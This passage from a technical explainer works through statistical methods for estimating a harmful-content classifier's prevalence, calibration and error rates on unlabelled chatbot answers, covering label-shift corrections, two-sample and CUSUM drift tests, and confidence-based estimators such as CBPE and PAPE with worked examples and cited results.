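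Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, estimate the calibration error itself. For each bin, they take the share of all target texts expected to be harmful and fall in that bin, and divide it by the observed share of target texts there. For the flagged bin this is 2 × 8% ÷ 20%, or 80% again. They then calculate the calibration error as usual, from the gaps between these figures and the bins' average scores.

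The table applies this to the guard in the example, assuming that the average scores in the two bins are still 0.84 and 0.05. The deployer could check that assumption without labels.

| | Human comments, 10% harmful | Machine text, 20% harmful | Machine text, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of flagged texts | 64% | 80% | 14% |
| Harmful share of unflagged texts | 2.3% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
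| Expected calibration error | 0.049 | 0.008 | 0.085 |

Calibration improves when prevalence doubles because the guard had overstated the risk, and the share of harmful texts is now closer to its scores. When prevalence falls to 1%, the overall error is still below 0.09, but among flagged texts the scores overstate the harmful share by 70 percentage points.

Popordanoska and colleagues tested their method on Amazon reviews, using four language models to predict the star ratings. They removed reviews so that all five ratings became equally common in the target. These are the calibration errors on the scale that the researchers use:

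| Model | Source | Target, measured with labels | Target, estimated without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.92 | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| Distilled RoBERTa | 1.71 | 3.50 | 3.36 |
| BERT | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| Distilled BERT | 2.37 | 4.37 | 4.41 |

The estimates reflected most of the increase for every model. However, the label shift assumption held by design, because the researchers changed only how many reviews of each rating the target contained. The results therefore show only that the estimator works when that assumption is true.

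The estimates also got worse when one class was rare in the source. In a test on tumour images, they moved further from the true error as positive examples became scarcer, down to 160 positives against 16,000 negatives. In another test, having fewer than 20 source examples per class made the weights unreliable. At an attack rate of 0.9%, a random sample of 1,000 Wikipedia comments would contain about nine attacks.

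Podkopaev and Ramdas give a bound on the error of a corrected bin. It has one part for errors in the source's calibration curve and another for errors in the weights:

total error ≤ 2 × (largest weight ÷ smallest weight) × (source error) + 2 × (largest weight error) ÷ (smallest weight)

The total error is the sum of the errors in the harmful and harmless shares, so it cannot exceed 2. If prevalence drops from 10% to 1%, the harmful weight is 0.1. A deployer who estimates 2% gets a weight of 0.2, and the second part of the bound alone is then 2, so the bound guarantees nothing. The actual mistake is smaller. The deployer would think that 25% of flagged texts were harmful when the true share was 14%.

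### When 1% of the texts are harmful

Harmful text may be much rarer in a chatbot's answers than in a comment section. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are harmful and the guard's error rates are the same as on comments. The guard flags 80 of the 100 harmful answers and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Precision falls from 64% on comments to about 14% on answers, only because harmful text is rarer.

The flag rate is now 5.75%, only 0.75 points above the false-positive rate, and the whole prevalence estimate rests on this small difference. A deployer who had measured the false-positive rate on 1,000 harmless comments would expect about 50 false positives, give or take seven. A count seven higher or lower changes the conclusions completely:

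| False positives in 1,000 harmless comments | Estimated prevalence | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 1.9% | 27% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 14% |
| 57 | 0.1% | 1% |

More than a quarter of such samples would give a count outside this range. The sampling error in the false-positive rate alone gives the prevalence estimate a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, about as large as the prevalence itself. Adding the sampling error in the flag rate raises the standard error to nearly 1 point, so about one estimate in seven would be negative. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining a classifier. A deployer who set a negative prevalence estimate to zero would conclude that every flag was a false positive, so reporting an interval is better. Here it would run from 0% to about 3%.

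More target texts barely help, since most of the error comes from the labelled comments. Using all 9,000 harmless comments from the source sample lowers the standard error to 0.4 points. Lipton and colleagues advise labelling equal numbers from each class when nothing is known about the target's prevalence, but a deployer who expects little harm needs a different split. When p is 1%, the standard-error formula multiplies the recall term by 0.0001 and the false-positive term by 0.98, so nearly all the labels should go to harmless text. The deployer still needs enough harmful comments to estimate recall roughly.

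A higher threshold can also reduce the standard error of the prevalence estimate. At a threshold of 0.9, the guard in the example flagged 50% of harmful comments and 1% of harmless ones. With 1,000 harmless comments, uncertainty in the false-positive rate contributes 0.6 percentage points of standard error instead of 0.9, even though the guard catches fewer harmful texts. The deployer can use this threshold for the estimate and keep the usual one for blocking.

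The label shift assumption also has to hold very precisely at this prevalence. If the false-positive rate on chatbot answers were 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would rise from 1% to 2.3%, and if it were 4%, the estimate would be slightly negative. Labelling more comments can't fix this, because the error comes from a difference between comments and answers.

### When the false-positive rate changes

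As the previous section showed, a deployer who assumes label shift between GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's texts will estimate the prevalence of hate at more than double its true value. Most of that error comes from the rise in Perspective's false-positive rate from 18.5% to 53.7%. To isolate the effect of that rise, suppose Perspective's recall was 95% on both models' texts.

With 31% of GPT-4's texts hateful, the flag rate would be 0.31 × 95% + 0.69 × 53.7%, or 66.5%. A deployer who carried over the error rates from GPT-3.5 would calculate:

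(66.5% − 18.5%) ÷ (95% − 18.5%) = 63%

| | Estimated under label shift | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 63% | 31% |
| Precision | 90% | 44% |
| False positives, as a share of all texts | 7% | 37% |

The estimate counts most of the false positives as hateful text, so the guard appears to have 90% precision even though more than half of its flags are wrong.

The size of the error follows from the prevalence formula:

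error in prevalence = [p × (change in recall) + (1 − p) × (change in false-positive rate)] ÷ (source recall − source false-positive rate)

Here it is 0.69 × 35.2 points ÷ 0.765, or about 32 points. Because harmless texts usually outnumber harmful ones, a change in the false-positive rate tends to matter more than an equal change in recall.

The correction would have failed even with the true prevalence. With a prevalence of 31% and GPT-3.5's error rates, the estimated precision is 70%, still far above the actual 44%. The prior-odds formula adjusts only for how common hateful text is, but Perspective was also worse at recognising GPT-4's harmless texts than GPT-3.5's. Any label-free estimate of calibration error based on these weights would be wrong for the same reason.

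A lower false-positive rate has the opposite effect and can hide harm. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, as in the comments, but its harmless answers are so polite that the guard flags only 2% of them instead of 5%. The flag rate falls to 9.8%, and the deployer would estimate the prevalence at 6.4%.

Lipton and colleagues recommend their correction as one of the first things to try, even when label shift doesn't hold. It takes little work, and in the GPT-4 example it moves the estimate in the right direction, from 72% hateful on the source to 63%, but that is less than a quarter of the way to 31%. The method is better suited to following one model over time. A deployer who has measured the guard's error rates on that model's answers can use the weekly flag rate to track prevalence, as long as the model and prompt style stay the same.

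## Testing for a change in the guard's scores

A deployer who doubts that the guard's error rates are the same on machine text as on comments can test whether its scores have changed. A significant result shows that the two samples differ, but not whether the guard makes more mistakes on machine text.

### Three ways to compare two samples

Black-box shift detection compares a classifier's outputs on the source with its outputs on the target. Lipton and colleagues, who introduced it alongside their estimation method, proved that if label shift holds and the guard's recall differs from its false-positive rate, the flag rate changes exactly when prevalence does. They also proved that without label shift, a change in the outputs still means the texts have changed, but unchanged outputs don't prove that the texts are the same.

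A two-sample test gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. At the 5% level, the deployer rejects "no change" when the p-value is below 0.05. Three tests are common:

- **The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test** uses every score. At each possible threshold, it compares the share of texts below the threshold in the two samples, and the statistic is the largest gap. In the running example, the flag rate rose from 12.5% to 20%, so the largest gap is at least 7.5 percentage points. With 10,000 texts in each sample, any gap above 1.9 points is significant.
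- **The chi-squared test** uses only the flags. If the flag rate were the same in both samples, each would have about 1,625 flagged texts, but the real counts are 1,250 and 2,000. Squaring each difference from the expected count, dividing by that count and adding up the results for flagged and unflagged texts gives 207. Anything above 3.84 is significant.
- **A domain classifier** is a new model that learns to tell source texts from target texts. The deployer trains it on half of the texts and tests it on the other half. If it is right significantly more often than a coin toss, the samples differ. It usually reads the texts themselves, so it can pick up differences that don't affect the guard's scores.

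### How many texts the tests need

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the standard comparison of these tests. The paper uses two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of animals and vehicles. It alters the target images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing part of one class, and reports how often each test detected the change.

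| Share of shifts detected | 100 target images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on the classifier's scores | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Chi-squared on the classifier's decisions | 22% | 46% | 57% |

The classifier's scores worked best, even though most of the alterations broke the label shift assumption. Its decisions worked worst on large samples, since they discard most of the information in the scores. Twenty images were enough to detect more than half of the large shifts, but even 10,000 images were enough to detect only 54% of the small ones. The only pure label shift, which removed part of one class, was among the harder changes to detect, with a detection rate of 40% at 1,000 images.

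A later comparison, in *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021), was less favourable to the scores. Across 21 tabular datasets, domain classifiers and tests on the input features did best among the single tests, and combining a feature test with a score test did better still. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also proved that some label shifts become harder to detect as the classifier gets weaker, and their experiments showed the same for other kinds of shift. A guard that barely separates harmful from harmless text is therefore also poor at detecting change.

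People run more score tests than a guard with two classes needs. Rabanser and colleagues had ten classes, so they ran one test per class and applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With two classes, the scores for "harmful" and "harmless" add up to 1, so testing either score gives the same result, and correcting for two tests halves the significance level unnecessarily.

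To set the significance level, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt split the source data at random 100 times, ran the test on each pair of halves and chose the level that gave a 5% false-alarm rate. A deployer can do the same with the labelled comments. However, random halves of one sample are more alike than comments from two different weeks, so the real false-alarm rate will probably be higher than 5%.

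### Why a significant result says little about errors

Human and machine text are easy to tell apart. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) converted texts to vectors and measured the cosine distance between them, which ranges from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). The average distance was 0.30 between two machine texts, 0.47 between two human texts and 1.60 between a human and a machine text. Their best detector of machine text had an AUC of 0.983.

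These distances probably exaggerate the natural gap, because the model that produced the vectors was trained contrastively, which pulls similar texts together and pushes others apart. The gap also shrank on texts altered to evade detection, where the average distance between human and machine texts (0.79) was smaller than that between two human texts (0.87). Ordinary chatbot answers are not altered this way. If a domain classifier can correctly tell whether a human or a machine wrote 90% of texts, ten held-out texts will usually be enough for a statistically significant result, but the deployer will learn only that a machine wrote the answers.

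Tests on the guard's scores ignore differences in style that don't affect the scores, but they too detect almost any real difference once the samples are large enough. With 100 texts in each sample, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds a difference at the 5% level if the largest gap between the two cumulative score distributions is about 19 percentage points. With a million texts in each, a gap of 0.2 points is enough, and two kinds of text are unlikely to have score distributions that close.

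Rabanser and colleagues found harmless shifts of this sort even among images. In one experiment, the source photographs showed objects from one side and the target photographs showed the same objects from the other. The tests easily detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also found a difference between the official training and test images of handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed were split at random, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

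A test can also respond more strongly to a harmless change than to a harmful one. Suppose a deployer has 500 texts in each sample and runs the chi-squared test on the flags:

| Change | Flag rate | False-positive rate | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm doubles in the running example | 12.5% → 20% | 5% → 5% | about 90% |
| Perspective, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 72% → 67% | 18.5% → 53.7% | about 40% |

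The second row uses the rates derived earlier from the hate-speech study by Shen and colleagues. The test usually detects the first change, which does not affect the error rates, but misses the second more than half the time.

More data would help with Perspective, but some changes in the error rates do not change the score distribution. Suppose half of the 1,000 harmful texts in the running example are replaced by harmless texts with exactly the same scores, such as friendly remarks full of swear words. The score distribution is still identical to that of the comments, but the false-positive rate has risen from 5% to 8.9% and precision has fallen from 64% to 32%.

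### The prevalence implied by each threshold

A deployer can use more of the information in the scores by repeating the earlier check of label shift at a second threshold. If label shift holds, the prevalence estimates from all thresholds must agree, apart from sampling error. Suppose the usual threshold is 0.5, and the guard flags 6% of the machine texts at the stricter threshold of 0.9.

| Score | Share of harmful comments | Share of harmless comments | Share of machine texts | Implied prevalence |
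|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or above | 80% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 or above | 50% | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 30% | 4% | 14% | 38% |

The usual threshold gives the same 20% as before, but the stricter one gives only (6 − 1) ÷ (50 − 1), or 10%. The third row covers the scores between the two thresholds, where there are too many machine texts for the number with very high scores.

With 10,000 texts in each sample, the standard errors of the first two estimates are about 0.7 and 0.6 points. The difference between them has a standard error of at most 0.9 points, so a gap of nearly 10 points can't be due to chance. The deployer should reject the label shift assumption and discard all three estimates. With 100 texts in each sample, the standard error would be about ten times as large, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

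Rejecting label shift doesn't show what happened instead. Prevalence may still be 10%, with more harmless texts getting middling scores, in which case precision has fallen to 40%. Alternatively, the calibration curve may have stayed the same within each of these score ranges, in which case prevalence is about 13% and precision is 57%, not far below the 64% on comments.

Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turned this comparison into a formal test that covers all thresholds at once:

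1. Mix the scores of harmful and harmless comments in every possible proportion, and find the mixture closest to the scores of the target texts.
2. Measure the remaining distance, for example as the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.
3. Simulate many samples in which label shift holds, using the estimated prevalence, and measure the same distance in each.
4. The p-value is the share of simulations with a distance at least as large as the real one.

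Vaz and colleagues point out that their test differs from black-box shift detection, which assumes label shift and tests whether prevalence has changed. On artificial data, their test rejected label shift about 5% of the time when it held, as intended, and usually detected violations that changed the shape of the score distribution.

They also describe a violation that the test can't detect. If harmless texts in the target get the same spread of scores as harmful texts, the target looks like a source sample in which every text is harmful, and the mixture fits perfectly. In one of their simulated cases, 60% of the target items were positive, but a deployer who trusted the test would have estimated 100%. The friendly swearing described above is a less extreme version of this.

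A classifier can also pass the test only because the samples were too small to reveal a violation. *Survival Inference with Label-Shifted, Label-Censored Source Data and Unlabeled Target Data* (2025), a statistics paper on survival times, reports a p-value of 0.104 from a test of label shift and treats this as support for the assumption. But if label shift were true, a disagreement at least this large would occur in only about one sample in ten, so the result is weak evidence against the assumption rather than evidence for it.

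A deployer can make the test stricter by comparing texts instead of scores. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source examples by the estimated class weights and then checking whether their features match those of the target examples. This would detect the friendly swearing, because those texts don't resemble hateful comments. But human and machine text differ in style, so the test would almost certainly reject label shift whether or not those differences affect the guard. The test on scores is more useful here, since the prevalence formula only requires that the distribution of scores within each class stay the same.

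### Testing every day

A deployer may want to repeat the test daily. Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes for 30 days and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which here means testing at the 0.17% level each day. With 10,000 texts in each sample, the gap needed for a significant result in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rises only from 1.9 to 2.7 points. But the deployer has to decide on the number of tests in advance, and a guard may stay in use indefinitely.

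Rules of thumb can be far worse than a proper test. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that never changed. One detector was the population stability index, which sorts values into bins, adds up the differences between two samples, and conventionally raises an alarm above 0.2. It gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. With ten bins, chance alone produces an average index of about 9 divided by the number of daily records, or 0.18 for 50 records, so a fixed limit of 0.2 can't suit every sample size.

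Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms in the same experiment, but the detailed results show identical counts with and without it.

### Adding up small changes

Daily tests also waste information, because each uses only one day's data. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over many days until they are convincing evidence of a change. Suppose the guard has been flagging 20% of a chatbot's answers, and the deployer wants to know if this rises to 22%. Each day, the deployer subtracts 21% (the usual rate plus half the rise) from the flag rate and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero whenever it turns negative. If the total starts at zero and the flag rate is 22%, 23% and 21.5% on three successive days, the total rises to 1, 3 and then 3.5 percentage points. The test signals a change when the total passes a limit.

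With 1,000 answers a day, standard approximations give these averages:

| Method | Time to detect a rise to 22% | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily test for a rise, 5% level | 2 days | 20 days |
| CUSUM, limit of 3 points | 4 days | 7 months |
| CUSUM, limit of 5 points | 6 days | 7 years |

The CUSUM takes a few days longer but gives far fewer false alarms. It can perform worse on real data. *KAISEN* (2026) describes a CUSUM that tracked a fairness measure of clinical risk models. At one limit, it detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, but also raised 27 false alarms. Raising the limit reduced the false alarms but lengthened the delay.

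The table also assumes that the usual flag rate is exactly 20%. An estimate of that rate from 10,000 answers has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. If the true rate were 20.4%, the second CUSUM would give a false alarm about every nine months instead of every seven years, because it would add up the same small error every day.

In an experiment in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026), one of the monitors used a CUSUM to track the share of verdicts in which Llama Guard 3 had low confidence. That share was 6.1% in the data used to set up the monitor and 7.3% in later data of the same kind. The monitor raised an alarm in all 90 runs without any real change.

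They got better results when they started with ordinary traffic and slowly added texts from a category of harm that had been absent, up to 30% of the total. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the guard's scores detected the change in all 100 runs, and gave no false alarms in 90 runs. In the median run, it detected the change when the new category made up 13.4% of the traffic. Their own monitor, which tracks flagged and unflagged texts separately, detected the change earlier, at 11.5%, but gave 14 false alarms.

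Sandoval and Topcu note that a guard's flag rate doesn't reflect harmful texts that the guard misses. The guard's scores can still reflect them if the missed texts score higher than ordinary harmless texts but below the threshold. This is a reason to monitor the scores as well as the flags.

### Choosing what to compare with

The reference in that experiment was earlier traffic of the same kind. A deployer who uses human comments as the reference will get an alarm almost at once and learn little from it. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows a similar problem in a study that didn't involve text. Its detector raised an alarm on 29 of 45 data sets with no faults, which would be a false-alarm rate of 64% if alarms were meant to indicate faults. It raised none on the 15 that came from the same conditions as its reference, so an alarm indicated only that conditions differed.

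To monitor over time, the deployer should therefore compare machine text with earlier machine text from the same model. This can detect a change, such as an update to the chatbot, but it can't measure how accurate the guard was to begin with. If the guard flagged 13% of harmless answers from the start, that rate becomes part of the baseline and won't trigger an alarm.

Updating the reference can make the test miss later changes. In a further experiment, Sandoval and Topcu added each new category of harm to the reference after detecting it and then introduced another. Two later categories, fraud and material harm, caused no alarm because the reference already contained so much harmful text that the new texts hardly changed the monitored counts.

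### Tests that allow constant checking

Anytime-valid tests allow a deployer to look at the results as often as they like. They use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each moment, with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that guarantee only for one moment chosen in advance. The intervals in a confidence sequence are wider, often by half or more, so the test takes longer to raise an alarm.

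These tests remain valid when checked repeatedly, but they don't solve the problem of missing labels. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) looks for changes in prevalence without labels, but assumes label shift. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) checks whether a proposed correction works, but needs some labelled results from the target. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method (2022) tracks a model's actual error rate and raises an alarm when the lower bound on that rate exceeds the upper bound on the source error rate. It works for any kind of shift, but needs a label for every text it counts.

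*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaced those labels with an error estimator, a second model trained on labelled source data to predict the first model's mistakes. The estimator only has to give most mistakes a higher value than most correct decisions, so its predictions don't have to be accurate.

In the running example, the guard is wrong about 650 of the 10,000 comments. Suppose the estimator picks out 500 comments as likely mistakes, of which 400 are real mistakes and 100, or 1% of all comments, are false suspicions. If the estimator then picks out 12% of the machine texts, the method subtracts the 1% to get a lower bound of 11% on the guard's error rate there. This is well above the 6.5% error rate on comments, so the method raises an alarm. The full method also allows for sampling error, using a confidence sequence for the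 machine texts.

The chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen level as long as false suspicions are no more common than they were on the source. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this condition always holds exactly, but any violations in their experiments were small.

A more sensitive version of the test compares the result only with the mistakes that the estimator caught on the source (4% in the example). On artificial shifts in tabular data, it detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimator's predictions instead detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. On models trained to predict income in one US state and then applied to other states and later years, the more sensitive version detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false.

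These results may not carry over to a guard that moves from comments to machine text. In the photograph experiment, for example, the harmful shift was an increase in pictures of blond men, which the classifier handled badly. The labelled data already contained such pictures, so the estimator could learn to recognise them, but a guard's estimator would have learned only from mistakes on comments.

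If the guard often wrongly flags comments that contain swearing, the estimator will mark every flagged answer that contains swearing as suspect, including hateful ones the guard was right to flag. False suspicions would then rise, and the guarantee against false alarms would no longer apply. If the guard makes a new kind of mistake, such as missing politely worded hate, the estimator may miss it and raise no alarm. The guarantee wouldn't help even if its condition held, because it only limits false alarms.

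## Estimating errors from the guard's own confidence

Some methods use the guard's own scores to estimate how many mistakes it makes, whereas a shift test can only show that the scores have changed. If a guard flags a text with a score of 0.9, and its scores are accurate as probabilities, there is a 10% chance that the flag is wrong. Adding up these chances over all the machine texts gives an expected number of mistakes, without any labels for those texts.

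In the running example, the guard misclassified 6.5% of the human comments (450 false positives and 200 misses). The deployer wants to know the error rate for the 10,000 machine texts, of which the guard flags 2,000.

### Average confidence

The guard's confidence in a decision is the score if it flags the text, and one minus the score if it doesn't. The simplest estimator uses only the average:

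estimated error rate = 1 − average confidence

In the example, the average score was 0.84 for flagged comments and 0.05 for unflagged ones. If those averages are the same on machine text, the estimated error rate is 0.20 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 7.2%.

The same calculation on the human comments gives an error rate of 6.4%, which is almost exactly right, but only because two mistakes happen to nearly cancel. It estimates about 200 false positives when there are actually 450, and about 440 misses when there are actually 200. These mistakes might not cancel on a sample with more flags.

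The deployer can avoid this problem by replacing the raw scores with the calibration curve measured on the comments, which gives a 64% chance of harm for flagged texts and 2.3% for unflagged ones. The estimated error rate is then 0.20 × 0.36 + 0.80 × 0.023, or 9.0%. This estimate is correct if the curve is the same for machine text, as in the "stable precision" explanation of the 20% flag rate.

### Correcting for overconfidence

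Classifiers are often more confident than they should be. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found that average confidence made image classifiers look too accurate on new kinds of images. They proposed using the difference of confidences instead:

estimated error rate = source error rate + (average source confidence − average target confidence)

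With the raw scores, this gives 6.5% + (93.6% − 92.8%), or 7.3%. The method assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same in both samples. If the guard is ten points too confident on both comments and machine text, the errors cancel, but if it is ten points too confident only on machine text, the estimate is ten points too low. With calibrated scores, the gap on the comments is zero and the estimate is 9.0% again.

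A second version of the method uses other labelled datasets to learn how much accuracy usually falls when confidence falls by one point. In tests, this nearly halved the prediction error on difficult natural shifts. But the learned ratio doesn't always carry over. Garg and colleagues learned it from altered images of familiar kinds of living things and applied it to unfamiliar kinds. The average prediction error fell from 24 to 13 percentage points, but their own method, which needed no such ratio, had an error of 10 points.

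Their method is average thresholded confidence. It has two steps:

1. On the source, find the confidence level that has the same share of texts below it as the guard's error rate. In the example, this picks out the 650 least confident decisions. Suppose they are the comments scoring between 0.2 and 0.8.
2. On the target, count the share of texts below the same confidence level. If 1,000 machine texts score between 0.2 and 0.8, the estimated error rate is 10%.

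Of the 650 least confident decisions, perhaps 300 are wrong and 350 are right, which leaves 350 mistakes among the more confident decisions. The method chooses the confidence level so that, on the source, the number of correct decisions below it equals the number of mistakes above it. It assumes that these two numbers are also equal on the target, so the scores need not be accurate probabilities.

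Garg and colleagues proved that this works in a simple artificial case. The classifier uses a genuine clue, which always points to the right class, and a misleading one, which usually does. If only the reliability of the misleading clue changes, the estimate converges on the true accuracy. If the genuine clue is weaker in the target data, the estimate is too optimistic. Moving from comments to chatbot answers could change both clues, because swearing may become a less reliable sign of harm and harmful texts may become more polite.

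On real data, the method was better than the alternatives but not precise enough for many guards. When Garg and colleagues tested it on a benchmark made from Civil Comments, the average gap between estimated and true accuracy was 7.1 percentage points, against 11.0 for both average confidence and the difference of confidences. That gap is larger than the guard's whole error rate in the running example, even though people wrote all the comments. On four image collections, the gap was 4 to 10 points when the target images showed familiar kinds of objects and 7 to 18 points when they showed new kinds. Machine text is probably more like the second case.

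All the estimates for the running example lie between 7% and 10%. The true error rate is 8% under "more harm" and 9% under "stable precision", but 14% under "more false positives" and 20% under "less accurate guard".

### Estimating false positives and misses separately

An overall error rate is of limited use when harmful text is rare, because a guard that never flags anything is wrong only as often as texts are harmful. Confidence-based performance estimation, or CBPE, estimates all four cells of the confusion matrix. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, describe the steps:

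1. Calibrate the scores on labelled source data.
2. Add up the scores of the flagged target texts. The total is the expected number of correct flags, and the remaining flags are false positives.
3. Add up the scores of the unflagged target texts. The total is the expected number of misses.
4. Calculate precision, recall or any other rate from these counts.

If the scores are calibrated, the 2,000 flagged machine texts should include 2,000 × 0.64 = 1,280 harmful ones, and the 8,000 unflagged texts should include about 183. The table compares these estimates with what the true values would be if one of the other explanations were correct.

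| | Measured on human comments | Machine text, raw scores | Machine text, calibrated scores | Truth under "more false positives" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 64% | 84% | 64% | 40% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 19% | 12.5% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 4% | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Error rate | 6.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 14% |

A deployer who skipped the first step might conclude that nothing had changed, because the error rates in the second column are almost the same as those on the comments. The deployer could detect the problem by applying the method to the raw scores on the comments, which gives a miss rate of 29% instead of 20%.

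CBPE also gives a range for each rate. It treats each flagged text as independently harmful with a probability equal to its score, then calculates how much the total could vary. If each of the 2,000 flagged texts has a 64% chance of being harmful, precision should be between about 62% and 66% in 95% of samples. This range doesn't account for errors in the calibration curve. Under "more false positives", the true precision is 40%, far outside the range.

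Kivimäki and colleagues prove that the estimated frequencies are right on average, and approach the truth in large samples, if the scores are calibrated *on the target*. The documentation for NannyML, an open-source monitoring tool that offers CBPE, also lists calibrated probabilities as a requirement. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024) show that when this condition is violated, the accuracy estimate can be wrong by at most the average calibration error on the target.

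In the example, under "more false positives", the calibrated scores overstate the harmful share by 24 points among flagged texts and understate it by 0.2 points among unflagged texts. The average calibration error is 0.20 × 24 + 0.80 × 0.2, or about 5 points, which equals the gap between the estimated 9% and the true 14%. The deployer can't calculate this bound without labels, because it depends on the target's calibration curve.

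### When the guard is confidently wrong

These estimators are circular because they evaluate the guard's decisions using the same scores that produced them. They therefore count a high-confidence mistake as almost certainly correct.

Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 flagged machine texts are harmless remarks with friendly swearing, and the guard gives every flagged text a score of 0.99. Average confidence now implies an error rate of 0.20 × 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 4.2%, and the difference of confidences gives 4.3%. Both estimates are lower than the 6.5% measured on comments, so the guard appears to have improved, although at least 12% of its decisions are wrong. Calibrating on the comments doesn't help if a comment scoring 0.99 was nearly always harmful.

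This can happen with real machine text. Zheng and colleagues' comment classifier had a calibration error of 0.31 on GPT-3's heated conversations, so an accuracy estimate based on its average confidence could have been off by up to 31 percentage points. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which reviews monitoring methods for risk-decision systems, describes the same problem under concept shift, when a model may stay confident in predictions that have become wrong.

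*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why average confidence tends to understate error. A score of 0.84 is 0.16 away from 1, the value for a harmful text, and 0.84 away from 0, the value for a harmless one. Average confidence compares each score with the guard's own decision instead of the true label, so it always counts the smaller distance, and no other set of labels would give a smaller total.

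Averaging the smaller distance gives the correct error rate if the scores are calibrated and an estimate that is too high if the guard is underconfident. But Zang and colleagues also identify a case in which the estimate must be too low. The number of false positives minus the number of misses equals the number of flags minus the number of harmful texts, so the error rate is at least the gap between the flag rate and the prevalence. If the guard flags 20% of machine texts and only 10% are harmful, at least 10% of its decisions are wrong, and estimates of 7.2% and 9.0% must both be too low. A deployer who knows the prevalence from another source can make this check without any labels.

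Their alternative keeps the scores but uses the class proportions from the source instead of the guard's decisions. In the example, this would mean treating 10% of machine texts as harmful and matching the 1,000 highest scores with harmful labels and the other 9,000 with harmless ones. If every flagged text has a raw score of 0.84, the average distance between score and label is (1,000 × 0.16 + 1,000 × 0.84 + 8,000 × 0.05) ÷ 10,000, or 14%.

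The method's estimate of 14% equals the true error rate under "more false positives", partly by luck. Under "more harm", the true rate is 8%, but the method would still give 14%. The method beat existing estimators on radar data, where Zang and colleagues could assume that the proportion of targets hardly changed. A guard's deployer usually doesn't know whether the proportion of harmful text has changed, and if it has, the method counts additional harm as additional errors.

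### Weighting comments that resemble machine text

Importance weighting starts from the labelled comments instead of the guard's confidence. Some comments resemble chatbot answers more than others, and the guard's mistakes on those comments should be a better guide to its mistakes on chatbot answers. The method weights each comment by how common such text is in the target divided by how common it is in the source. The estimated error rate is the weighted share of comments the guard got wrong.

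The weights come from a domain classifier, like the one used in shift tests, that estimates the probability h that a text belongs to the target:

weight = (number of source texts ÷ number of target texts) × h ÷ (1 − h)

When the samples are the same size, a comment with a 50% chance of being machine-written gets a weight of 1, and one with a 75% chance gets a weight of 3.

Białek and colleagues combine these weights with CBPE in a method called probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE). It fits the calibration curve on the weighted comments, then adds up the new probabilities as before. This can fix the curve in the earlier example, where insults made up three-quarters of the comments scoring 0.8 but a quarter of the chatbot answers with that score, and friendly swearing made up the rest of each group. PAPE would weight the insults by 1/3 and the friendly swearing by 3, so the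 curve at 0.8 would fall from 70% to the correct 30%.

The researchers tested PAPE on US census data, using 959 combinations of dataset and model. The models were trained on 2015 records, the estimators used labelled records from 2016, and the targets were batches of 2,000 records from 2017 and 2018. The table gives the average absolute estimation error, divided by the standard error of a rate measured on 2,000 labelled records.

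| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 2.56 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

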